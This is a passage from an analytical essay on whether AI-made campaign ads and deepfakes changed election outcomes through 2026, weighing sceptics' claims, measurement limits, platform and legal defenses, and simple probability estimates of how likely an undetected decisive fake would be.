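The ads could have helped or hurt the party that paid for them by one point. Comparing results with expectations would not reveal an effect that small, because districts usually depart from the national swing by more than that.

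Comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber measured AI content in the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and found that incumbents produced significantly less of it than challengers. Since incumbents usually win, AI would appear to hurt candidates' chances even if it won them votes. A party that expects to lose may also take risks that a party ahead in the polls avoids.

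The 435 House races also shared a national mood, an unpopular party and many of the same ads, so they can't be counted as 435 separate tests. The main targets of AI ads had a large lead that year, and the election might have gone differently if the parties had been evenly matched. Even in a national landslide, some local races are close. At least twelve House contests finished within 2 points, about the usual share, and one effective late fake could have changed the winner in any of them.

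Better evidence is available for television ads. Campaigns buy airtime by media market, so neighboring counties with similar voters can see quite different ads if they are in different markets. A researcher could use the Wesleyan data to find where the AI ads ran, then compare how the vote changed on each side of the market boundaries. The method wouldn't work for clips that spread online, because they cross those boundaries easily.

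### How the sceptics did

The sceptics' main claim, that AI fakes would not decide national elections, has held up through November 2026. *Beyond the deepfake hype* showed that the strongest supposed exception, Slovakia in 2023, looks weak once the circumstances are clear. But the sceptics rarely gave probabilities either. They called the fears "overblown" without setting a deadline or a test, and someone who saw a 10% chance of a decisive fake each year could use that word as easily as someone who saw no chance.

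They were less accurate about volume. Counts of reported cases in 2024 suggested there was little AI content to worry about. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a study that found AI had made roughly 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 presidential election, and their own measurements show campaigns' use of AI rising significantly from 2023 to 2025, before the 2026 ads appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that they had predicted there would be no flood of misinformation, and that many of these images were jokes or decoration. That defense applies better to the singing parody than to the altered monologue.

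Their picture of campaign use as mostly benign has also held up poorly, because it assumed that campaigns would be open about using AI. The exemplary cases in the audit were people who said they were using it, but by October 2026 more than 70% of the known AI ads did not disclose it. Laws seem to have made little difference. Twenty-six states had passed rules on deceptive AI content in elections by 2025, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in those states did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though they produced modestly less in federal races. Most of the laws cover only deceptive material, so candidates may have obeyed them without using any less AI.

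Evidence about trust gives some support both to those who warned about deepfakes and to those who thought the warnings were overblown. In August 2024, viral posts claimed that real photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony that this followed months of warnings about fakes. Simon and Altay similarly argue that alarm about AI could itself lower people's satisfaction with democracy. Kapoor and Narayanan list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of AI but leave it out of their analysis. Nobody has separated the distrust that fakes cause from the distrust that warnings about them cause, so the harm is plausible but hard to attribute to either.

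In a related criticism, the commentary site FiftyPlusOne suspects that AI campaign ads do little for the candidates who use them and wear down voters' trust. Brookings researchers had allowed for such an outcome, arguing that many of the fears were exaggerated but that AI might still do real harm by changing how people make and spread information.

### Why so few effects are visible

There is no proven case of a late deepfake changing the winner of an election. This could be because the effects are small, forgers have been unlucky, defenses have worked, or nobody can measure the effects that occur.

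Defenses against deepfakes certainly had some effect in 2024. After the New Hampshire robocall, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, according to Tuquero's *'Not the AI election'* (2024). OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed an accord that February promising to detect and label deceptive election content (The New Republic). The companies estimate that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and Meta's image generator refused 590,000. Many of those requests must have been for jokes, and a determined forger could use another program.

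Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, are the best evidence against the view that defenses are the main reason deepfakes caused less disruption than forecast. Slowing down a video of Harris did not require a chatbot, and rules against AI content did not apply to it. Cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made fakes many times over and met fewer obstacles, yet nobody has shown that they decided an election either. If defenses against AI had been preventing serious harm, cheap fakes should have done more damage.

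Defenses may matter more against the rare dangerous fake than against the average one. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told The American Prospect that campaigns should attach a digital watermark to their authentic videos so that voters can recognise them. This would help with a doctored speech but not with an invented phone call, since candidates don't watermark private conversations.

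Several of the best-known late fakes targeted candidates who won by 34 points or more, but fakes in close races would rarely have changed the winner either. If each late fake in a close race has a one-in-200 chance of changing the winner, there is a 78% chance that fifty of them would leave every result unchanged. A record with no changed results is therefore likely under this estimate, without any special luck, and does little to confirm it.

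Poor measurement is the most troublesome explanation, because it weakens the record as evidence for either side. Suppose that in 2018 an alarmed forecaster put the yearly chance of a deepfake deciding a national election somewhere at 20%, and a sceptic put it at 2%. If everyone would notice such an event, the chance of nine years without one is 13% on the alarmed view and 83% on the sceptical one, so the record would favor the sceptic by about six to one.

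Now suppose that people would recognise only one decisive fake in five, since polls can't detect a one-point shift and private messages leave no public trace. Nine years without a recognised case would then have a 69% chance on the alarmed view and a 96% chance on the sceptical one, so the record would favour the sceptics by only 1.4 to one. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but it shows how much the sceptics' apparent victory depends on the belief that people would notice if a fake decided an election.

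The independent evidence for small effects therefore deserves more weight than the clean record. It comes from experiments that track votes, real scandals that moved margins by a point or two, and audience figures far smaller than the whole electorate. This evidence would support the sceptics even without any count of deepfakes. But it describes typical fakes, and Brookings had singled out a less typical case, a last-minute, hard-to-debunk fake of an event involving a candidate. None of the forecasting questions listed here covered that case.
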